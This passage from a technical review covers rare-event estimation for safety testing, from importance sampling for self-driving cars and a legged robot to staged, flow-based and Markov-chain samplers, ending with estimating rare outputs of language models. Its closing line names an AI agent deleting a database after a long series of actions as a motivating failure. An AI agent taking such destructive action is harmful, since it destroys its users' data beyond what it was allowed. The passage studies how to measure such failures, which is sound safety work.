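The two methods agreed on the crash rate within their precision, but the check is limited because the plain simulation would contain only about 37 crashes at a rate of $1.58\times10^{-7}$ per run. Its uncertainty is therefore around 16%, too large to reveal whether the other method missed a kind of crash that makes up a tenth of the total. The comparisons by crash type and severity are weaker still, because they divide those 37 crashes into smaller groups.

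The same approach worked on longer drives and wider roads:

| Drive | Lanes | Plain runs needed | D2RL runs needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 2 | $1.9\times10^8$ | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 400 m | 3 | $1.0\times10^8$ | 44,000 | 2,300 |
| 2 km | 2 | $4.8\times10^7$ | 24,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 km | 3 | $2.5\times10^7$ | 17,000 | 1,500 |
| 4 km | 2 | $2.9\times10^7$ | 13,000 | 2,200 |
| 4 km | 3 | $9.4\times10^6$ | 4,500 | 2,100 |
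| 25 km | 3 | $1.7\times10^6$ | 1,800 | 940 |

The D2RL figures are averages over repeated tests. Feng and colleagues calculated the figures for plain simulation from the Monte Carlo formula. For the first row, they also ran enough plain simulations to confirm the number. A calculated figure is inversely proportional to the assumed crash rate, so underestimating that rate would exaggerate the speed-up.

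On a three-lane road, lengthening each drive from 400 metres to 25 kilometres raises the total distance D2RL has to simulate from about 18,000 to 45,000 km, while plain testing needs roughly 40 million km for either length. Longer drives contain more critical moments, so the weights have more chances to become uneven. Still, a 2.5-fold loss of efficiency is small for a drive more than 60 times as long.

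In a model of a real German roundabout, D2RL needed 3,760 runs, compared with 8.9 million for plain testing. The highway traffic also worked with a different driving model without retraining, and testing with it was still about 1,000 times faster than plain testing.

These counts exclude training, which ran on 500 processor cores and used 60,000 time steps per iteration. If only critical steps count towards that total, as the description of the software implies, each iteration in the basic test takes about 27 million simulated steps. The 91,000 test runs, at 30 metres per second, amount to only about 12 million steps. After roughly 900 training iterations, training and testing together would take as many simulated steps as plain testing. The saving in simulation therefore depends on how long training takes and how many cars the tester evaluates with the same trained traffic.

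### The test tracks

Physical tests are so slow and expensive that the computation needed for training matters much less. Feng and colleagues tested a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a 4-km highway loop at the American Center for Mobility and on the urban streets of Mcity, both in Michigan. The other vehicles were virtual. A simulator moved them in response to the car and sent their positions to it by radio, so a crash was an overlap between the car and a virtual vehicle in the simulation and damaged nothing.

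With the trained traffic, the estimates reached ±30% precision after about 156 tests on the highway loop and 117 at Mcity. Plain testing would take 25 million and 21 million tests, more than 100,000 times as many. Those two figures must have been calculated rather than measured, since 25 million laps of the loop would be 100 million km. For the estimates to reach that precision in so few tests, the car must have crashed into virtual vehicles at least 24 or 25 times on each track.

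This speed-up is much larger than the 2,000-fold speed-up in simulation, but the two are not comparable. Feng and colleagues expected the full traffic model to require around 10,000 laps, too many for an academic group, so they replaced it with randomised versions of two simple traffic formulas. The crash rates from the tracks therefore apply to simplified traffic. The car also received the other vehicles' positions directly, so the tests covered its planning and control but not its ability to detect vehicles with cameras or lidar. The tests show that the method can run with a real car in the loop, despite an average communication delay of 33 milliseconds.

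Any crash rate from this method also depends on how realistic the traffic model is. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023), a related study, says such tests require a high-fidelity simulator and notes that people may drive differently around a self-driving car. Feng and colleagues varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, leaving weather and other conditions to future work.

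### Later work

The code and processed data are public, so other groups can repeat the simulations. The main follow-up studies share authors with the 2023 paper and extend the method without independently replicating it.

Yang, Bai and colleagues reduced the dependence on a single surrogate by combining three, with normal, aggressive and conservative driving styles, so that one could find a critical state that another missed. In their test, a car overtakes two vehicles, and each run has more than 1,400 variables. With equal shares for the three surrogates, the estimates for all three tested cars converged to the correct crash rates 27 to 36 times faster than with plain testing.

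They then adjusted the shares for each car. A dense learning method estimated the car's true crash probabilities in critical states, and a regression chose the mixture of surrogates that best matched those probabilities. This took 35,000 to 49,000 tests per car and raised the speed-up to between 43 and 46. When one surrogate was identical to the tested car, the method gave it 95% of the mixture. The convergence proof assumes that the surrogates together mark every truly critical state as critical, so the method reduces the risk of missing a state but cannot rule it out. The speed-ups are far below 2,000, although the scenarios differ too much for a direct comparison.

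In 2026, Liu and colleagues built sparse control into a proposed third-party safety test for self-driving cars. The car must first pass a set of known scenarios, such as a cut-in or a pedestrian crossing the street. A statistical test then estimates its crash rate in simulated traffic. Liu and colleagues still modify only the most critical vehicle, but they set its behaviour with a formula based on the criticality score instead of a trained network.

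Liu and colleagues also change the nominal distribution. Driving data contain too few crashes to show how often human drivers cause them, so in the new traffic model each vehicle has a small chance of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. They adjust the rates of these errors until the simulated mix of crash types matches real statistics. Their method assumes that the frequency of each crash type grows in proportion to the rates of the errors that cause it. This holds only for small changes, so they keep each new error rate between half and double the previous one, then simulate again.

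The formula for the critical vehicle needs correcting. The text describes a weighted average of natural behaviour and the normalised criticality scores, but the printed equation leaves out the natural part and multiplies the scores by a constant of 3,000. Since the normalised scores sum to 1, the probabilities would sum to 3,000. Without the natural part, the critical vehicle could also never make a manoeuvre that the surrogate gives a score of zero, and the estimate would miss any crash that such a manoeuvre causes.

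## Choosing between this method and other samplers

Training a proposal policy by policy gradient suits tests in which failures are very rare, disturbances occur throughout the run, and the simulator exposes its state and the probability of each disturbance. In other tests, a simpler sampler may be enough, and sometimes one can just run ordinary simulations and count the failures.

| Feature of the test | Points to a trained, state-dependent proposal | Points elsewhere |
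|---|---|---|
| Cost of counting | Counting would take far more runs than training | Counting is affordable, or the budget is only a few hundred runs (surrogate model) |
| Horizon | Events during the run decide the outcome | Starting conditions decide it (scenario parameters) |
| Disturbance dimensions | A few at each step | Two or three in the whole test (surrogate model) |
| Failure modes | The state shows which mode is near, or the tester trains several proposals | Many separate modes, all with near misses (staged sampling with a large population) |
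| Simulator access | State and disturbance probabilities | Whole disturbance sequences only (staged or Markov-chain sampling), or pass/fail only (surrogate model) |

### When counting is nearly enough: a legged robot

Measuring a failure probability of $10^{-3}$ to within ±30% takes 30,000 plain Monte Carlo runs by the $30/\mu$ rule. PG-AIS used more than that on the pendulum, so training a proposal would be wasted effort unless each run takes a lot of computation.

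*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is a closely related study. It tests a walking policy for the Go2, a four-legged robot, in simulation. At each of up to 30 steps, the tester places a bump or dip near the robot. The bump or dip's forward distance, sideways offset, radius and height each take one of ten values, which gives 10,000 possible disturbances, all equally likely under the nominal distribution. The robot fails if it falls, hits something hard, gets stuck or runs out of time.

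The proposal depends on the state, but it comes from a classifier instead of a policy gradient. The classifier takes the robot's state, the nearby ground and a candidate bump, and scores the risk of failure. Its training data label the last four steps of each failing run as dangerous. The proposal samples bumps in proportion to their scores, mixed with 1% uniform sampling. Since the nominal distribution is uniform, sampling in proportion to the scores is the ideal formula with the score in place of $v$. The simulator returns to uniform sampling when no score exceeds 0.3 or when a guard on the accumulated weight is triggered. The estimate stays unbiased because each weight uses the probabilities from which the bump was actually sampled.

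The scores are not true probabilities because He et al. kept only about one in 100 safe steps for training, which multiplies the apparent odds of failure by about 100. A perfect classifier would score a 1% risk at 0.50 and a 10% risk at 0.92, so the proposal would favour the riskier case by a factor of 1.8, when the ideal factor is 10. The proposal is therefore more cautious than the ideal one. This caution reduces efficiency somewhat but probably helps prevent extreme weights.

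The 119,990 weighted runs gave an estimated failure rate of $3.58\times10^{-4}$. A specialist policy was then trained on risky terrain, and the classifier switched between it and the original. This combination had an estimated failure rate of $1.47\times10^{-4}$ over 120,000 runs, 59% lower. In 119,920 matched pairs of runs, only the original policy failed in 681 pairs and only the combination failed in 335.

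The proposal produced at least 681 failures of the original policy, compared with about 43 expected under uniform bumps. But 43 failures are enough for ±25% precision, so the same number of runs with uniform bumps would have given a usable estimate. Those runs would also have provided a check that didn't depend on the classifier, which matters because the same classifier selects the training data, controls the switch and selects the test bumps. If it misses some kind of fall, the specialist doesn't learn to avoid that fall and the test rarely samples it.

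### A few inputs: scenario parameters and surrogate models

When a run's starting conditions largely determine its outcome, the tester can sample those conditions, such as positions and speeds, from a proposal distribution and let the run proceed without further intervention. O'Kelly and colleagues did this for highway driving with the cross-entropy method and reported speed-ups of 2 to 20 times over plain Monte Carlo. Uesato and colleagues instead trained a model to predict failure from the starting conditions, using data that included runs of earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which fail more often.

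These methods only need a simulator that accepts the parameters and reports the outcome, and the weight contains only the parameters' probability ratio, however long the run. They work poorly when a crash depends on what happens later in the run. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) make this criticism of Uesato's approach in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*. In the earlier variance formula, every later disturbance counts as randomness that the tester doesn't control. If a crash happens only when another driver swerves halfway through, even the best choice of starting position may leave it almost as rare as before.

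Sampling starting conditions is especially useful for physical tests, where it may be impossible to control each disturbance. He and colleagues also tested a robot arm that puts a banana on a plate, using a risk model to choose object positions. From 50 real trials, they estimated that the original policy fails 11.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 6.2% to 16.7%. Plain testing would need roughly 140 trials for an interval of that width. Their reported effective sample size of 12.4 looks much worse because it includes the weights of successful trials.

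A surrogate model replaces most of the simulations. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values at untested points and the uncertainty of each prediction. The method uses three rules to choose the next simulations: the first selects conditions where the model is uncertain, the second selects conditions near the predicted boundary between safety and failure, and the third selects conditions inside the predicted failure region. All three rules account for how likely the conditions are in operation. The method then estimates the failure probability by importance sampling on the surrogate, which takes very little compute to run.

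The method needs only a pass or fail result from the simulator, not a graded failure score. Moss and colleagues applied it to a neural network that detects runways in simulated images, with two inputs, the glide-slope angle and the distance to the runway. Across their tests, they report more accurate estimates with orders of magnitude fewer samples.

The method does not scale to long disturbance sequences. Fitting the Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of runs, and 100,000 runs would need a matrix of $10^{10}$ numbers, or about 80 gigabytes. Covering the inputs is harder still, since trying only one high and one low value for each of the pendulum's 20 torques would take about a million runs. The estimate also depends on the surrogate's accuracy, because importance weights cannot recover a failure region that the surrogate misclassifies as safe.

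### Learned values without a policy gradient

Long runs with many interactions call for a proposal that reacts to the state, but the tester can also get one by learning $v(s)$, the probability of failure from each state. In Accelerated Policy Evaluation (APE), Xu and colleagues update this value after every time step:

$$v(s_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,v(s_t) + \alpha\,\frac{p(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)}\,v(s_{t+1}),$$

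where $\alpha$ is a learning rate and $v$ is 1 after a failure and 0 after a safe ending. They then move the proposal towards the ideal formula, $p(x \mid s)\,v(s'_x)/v(s)$. Each update contains one probability ratio instead of a product over the whole run, which avoids the explosive growth of weights during training. APE needs the same access to the simulator as a policy gradient does.

For a finite table of states and disturbances, the values and the proposal provably converge to the correct ones. For continuous problems, a Gaussian process stores the values, and the disturbances come from a normalising flow, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into a more complicated one. The resulting distribution can have several peaks, which avoids one weakness of the normal distributions in PG-AIS.

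The hardest test was a left turn across a junction with one other car, where the true crash probability was $1.70\times10^{-6}$. APE converged after about 1,000 runs of roughly three steps each, and by then 75% of runs ended in a crash. Plain simulation would need about 1.76 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

The estimates were much less impressive. Over five repetitions they averaged $2.8\times10^{-6}$, with a standard deviation of $2.9\times10^{-6}$, which is larger than the true probability. The root mean squared error was $3.07\times10^{-6}$, larger than the error from always estimating zero. A version that divided the states and disturbances into cells gave an average estimate about 1,400 times too high.

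APE's trouble comes partly from reporting the learned value of the starting state as the failure probability, so any error in the learned function becomes an error in the estimate. It would be safer to freeze the learned proposal and average weighted failures over new runs. In this test, APE also had to start with a wider disturbance distribution, because otherwise it would have had no crashes to learn from.

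### Staged methods

Subset simulation doesn't need to read the state at all. It writes the failure probability as a product of much larger probabilities:

$$\mu = \Pr(f > \gamma_1)\;\Pr(f > \gamma_2 \mid f > \gamma_1)\cdots\Pr(f > \gamma \mid f > \gamma_{K-1}).$$

The tester starts with ordinary runs and sets $\gamma_1$ at the score that, say, the top tenth exceed. Markov chains then start from those top runs, make small changes to their disturbances and reject any change that drops the score below $\gamma_1$. The top tenth of the new runs set $\gamma_2$, and so on. The threshold rises much as it does in PG-AIS, but this method learns no policy and multiplies the stage probabilities instead of weighting the failures.

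For the pendulum, four stages of 0.1 and a last one of 0.2 give $2\times10^{-5}$. With 1,000 independent runs per stage, the relative standard deviation would be

$$\sqrt{4\times\frac{0.9}{0.1\times1000} + \frac{0.8}{0.2\times1000}} = 0.20,$$

for a total of 5,000 runs. Plain counting would need 1.25 million runs for the same precision. In practice the saving is smaller, because successive runs in a Markov chain resemble each other.

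The simulator has to replay a run with altered disturbances and return a graded score. If a failure mode has no near misses, the early thresholds may discard the runs that lead to it. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, warn that too few samples at any stage can make the final estimate very inaccurate. They add that a variant that uses a single importance-sampling proposal instead of the chains can converge on one failure mode.

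Neural bridge sampling also moves towards failure in stages. Bridge sampling uses samples from two overlapping distributions to estimate the ratio of their normalising constants. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) combine it with a normalising flow that reshapes the space so that neighbouring distributions overlap better. They prove guarantees on the method's statistical and computational efficiency. However, the method requires training a flow, and a poor fit would leave little overlap between the distributions.

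### Normalising-flow proposals

Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, measured how much a flow can help. They trained it on the outcomes of ordinary simulations, such as an aircraft's final altitude and pitch. The flow maps these outcomes to a space where they follow a standard normal distribution. They searched that space for failures with two methods, the cross-entropy method and sequential importance sampling. The latter reweights a population of samples in stages and moves them with Markov chains.

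The table shows average errors relative to the reference rate. The last column is the standard error the tester could expect from simply counting failures in the flow's training runs.

| System | Outcome variables | Failure rate | Staged, without flow | Staged, with flow | Cross-entropy, with flow | Counting the training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 3 | 0.72% | −91% | +50% | +46% | ±3.7% |
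| Racing car | 8 | 0.62% | −95% | −5% | −4% | ±1.8% |
| F-16 | 12 | 0.43% | −100% | −66% | −61% | ±1.5% |

The flow greatly improved both searches, but training it took between 100,000 and a million simulations. At these failure rates, those simulations already contained hundreds or thousands of failures, and counting them would have estimated the failure rate more accurately than the flow did on all three systems.

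Kruse and colleagues point out that a tester can reuse a trained flow when the definition of failure changes. This helps if the new failures are too rare to appear in the stored runs, but the flow must then be accurate in a region where it had little or no training data. The method also approximates each failure region by an ellipsoid around example failures and uses it to classify new samples without rerunning the simulator. Any error in the flow or the ellipsoid therefore remains in the estimate.

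### Markov chains that start from a known failure

Lipkis and Agogino (2025) replace importance weights with Markov chains that start from a likely failure found by reinforcement learning. At each step, the chain randomly changes the disturbances. If the new trajectory $\tau'$ still fails, it replaces the current trajectory $\tau$ with probability $\min(1, p(\tau')/p(\tau))$. Starting from a likely failure shortens the time the chain takes to reach the right region.

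Such a chain shows what failures look like but not how common they are. To get the probability, let $d(\tau)$ be the closest that a run came to failure, with $d = 0$ if it failed. Let $p_s$ be the nominal distribution with each run's probability multiplied by $e^{-s\,d(\tau)}$ and then rescaled. At $s=0$ this is $p$, and as $s$ grows it approaches $q^*$. Differentiating the logarithm of the scaling constant gives

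$$\log\mu = -\int_0^\infty \mathbb{E}_{p_s}[d(\tau)]\,ds.$$

Lipkis and Agogino use an equivalent formula. They pick 10,000 points along the path from $p$ to $q^*$ and run a chain of 1,000 steps at each. These 10 million runs produced the drone estimate reported earlier, which was 13% too low.

Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates of $\log\mu$ were too high by about 0.7 standard errors on average. At the uncertainty of the published run, that would make a typical estimate of $\mu$ about 50% too high. The bias shrinks as the number of samples grows, and its cause is unknown. It may arise because every chain starts from a failing run and the algorithm counts the chain's first steps, before it has moved away from failure. Discarding those steps would test this.

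To run the chain, you must be able to set the disturbances and know their probabilities, but you don't need access to the simulator's state. For the drone, even the initial search chose only random seeds. The chain's main weakness is that it works poorly with many disturbances, because the published algorithm changes all of them at once, by amounts as large as the disturbances themselves. For standard normal disturbances, even without the requirement to fail, it would accept about 31% of changes with five disturbances, 4% with 20 and one in 400,000 with 100. Smaller changes would be accepted more often, but the chain would explore more slowly.

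Chain-based samplers also have difficulty with separate failure modes, because a chain has to cross a region without failures to get from one mode to another. In the second test, a programming error switches off a hovering drone's position control along the diagonals of a square, so the drone can drift out at any of the four corners. By symmetry, failures should be equally common at each corner, but the sampled failures were still uneven because of the initial search. SPAIS is a useful compromise for long runs, because it uses chains only to guide training and computes the final estimate with ordinary importance weights.

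### Rare outputs of language models

A language model is close to an ideal simulator for a trained proposal because the text so far is the state, the model gives the exact probability of every possible next token, and nothing else is random. Yang and colleagues used these properties to test Iterative Unalignment on 319 events, some with probabilities near $10^{-9}$, in GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma-2. The events were a given token appearing, several tokens appearing in a set order or in any order, and a classifier rating the text as profane.

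Counting is too slow to check estimates this small. For single tokens, they instead added up the model's probability of producing the token $v$ at each step until it first appears:

$$\hat\mu = \sum_{t=1}^{T} p(v \mid s_t)\,\mathbb{1}\{v \text{ has not yet appeared}\}.$$

Every ordinary text then contributes to the reference value, even if it doesn't contain the token. The trick requires knowing exactly which token completes the event, so it can rarely be used for a controller's crashes.

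For single tokens in GPT-2 with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, the trained proposals reduced total computation, including training, by factors of about 1,750 for texts of 10 tokens, 1,660 for 30 and 949 for 50. The target was again for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value.

For more common events, training took more computation than it saved. The table shows four events in which three tokens must appear in order within ten tokens.

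| Event probability | Texts needed by counting | Texts needed after training | Saving without training cost | Saving with training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.6\times10^{-3}$ | 1,156 | 96 | 12× | 0.017× |
| $1.0\times10^{-4}$ | 28,999 | 256 | 113× | 0.42× |
| $3.0\times10^{-5}$ | 99,215 | 256 | 388× | 1.4× |
| $1.3\times10^{-6}$ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 2,090× | 35× |

In every row, training and sampling together take about as much compute as generating 68,000 ordinary texts (the number counting needs divided by the overall saving), and almost all of that compute goes to training. At this loose standard, counting needs about $3/\mu$ texts, so training saves compute when the probability is below about $4\times10^{-5}$. With a ±30% target, counting needs ten times as many texts, which would raise the break-even probability to around $4\times10^{-4}$ if the proposal could meet that target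 with little extra compute.

Events that could happen in more ways were harder to estimate. When three tokens could appear in any order, the largest saving was 196-fold excluding training and 11-fold including it. Yang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the need to cover every ordering.

They also tried Dorman and colleagues' Markov-chain sampler for language models, giving it 1.38 times the compute that their own method used to train and then make an estimate from 128 texts. The sampler was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of events with probabilities below about $10^{-5}$. It makes local changes to existing texts, so it has difficulty reaching isolated groups of rare texts.

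All these probabilities are for a fixed prompt, so they don't include variation between users' requests. Yang and colleagues also chose events whose probabilities they could verify. They needed so many repeated estimates that they could only use models of up to 2.6 billion parameters and texts of up to 50 tokens. They have not yet tested the method on the failures that motivate it, such as an AI agent deleting a database after a long series of actions.
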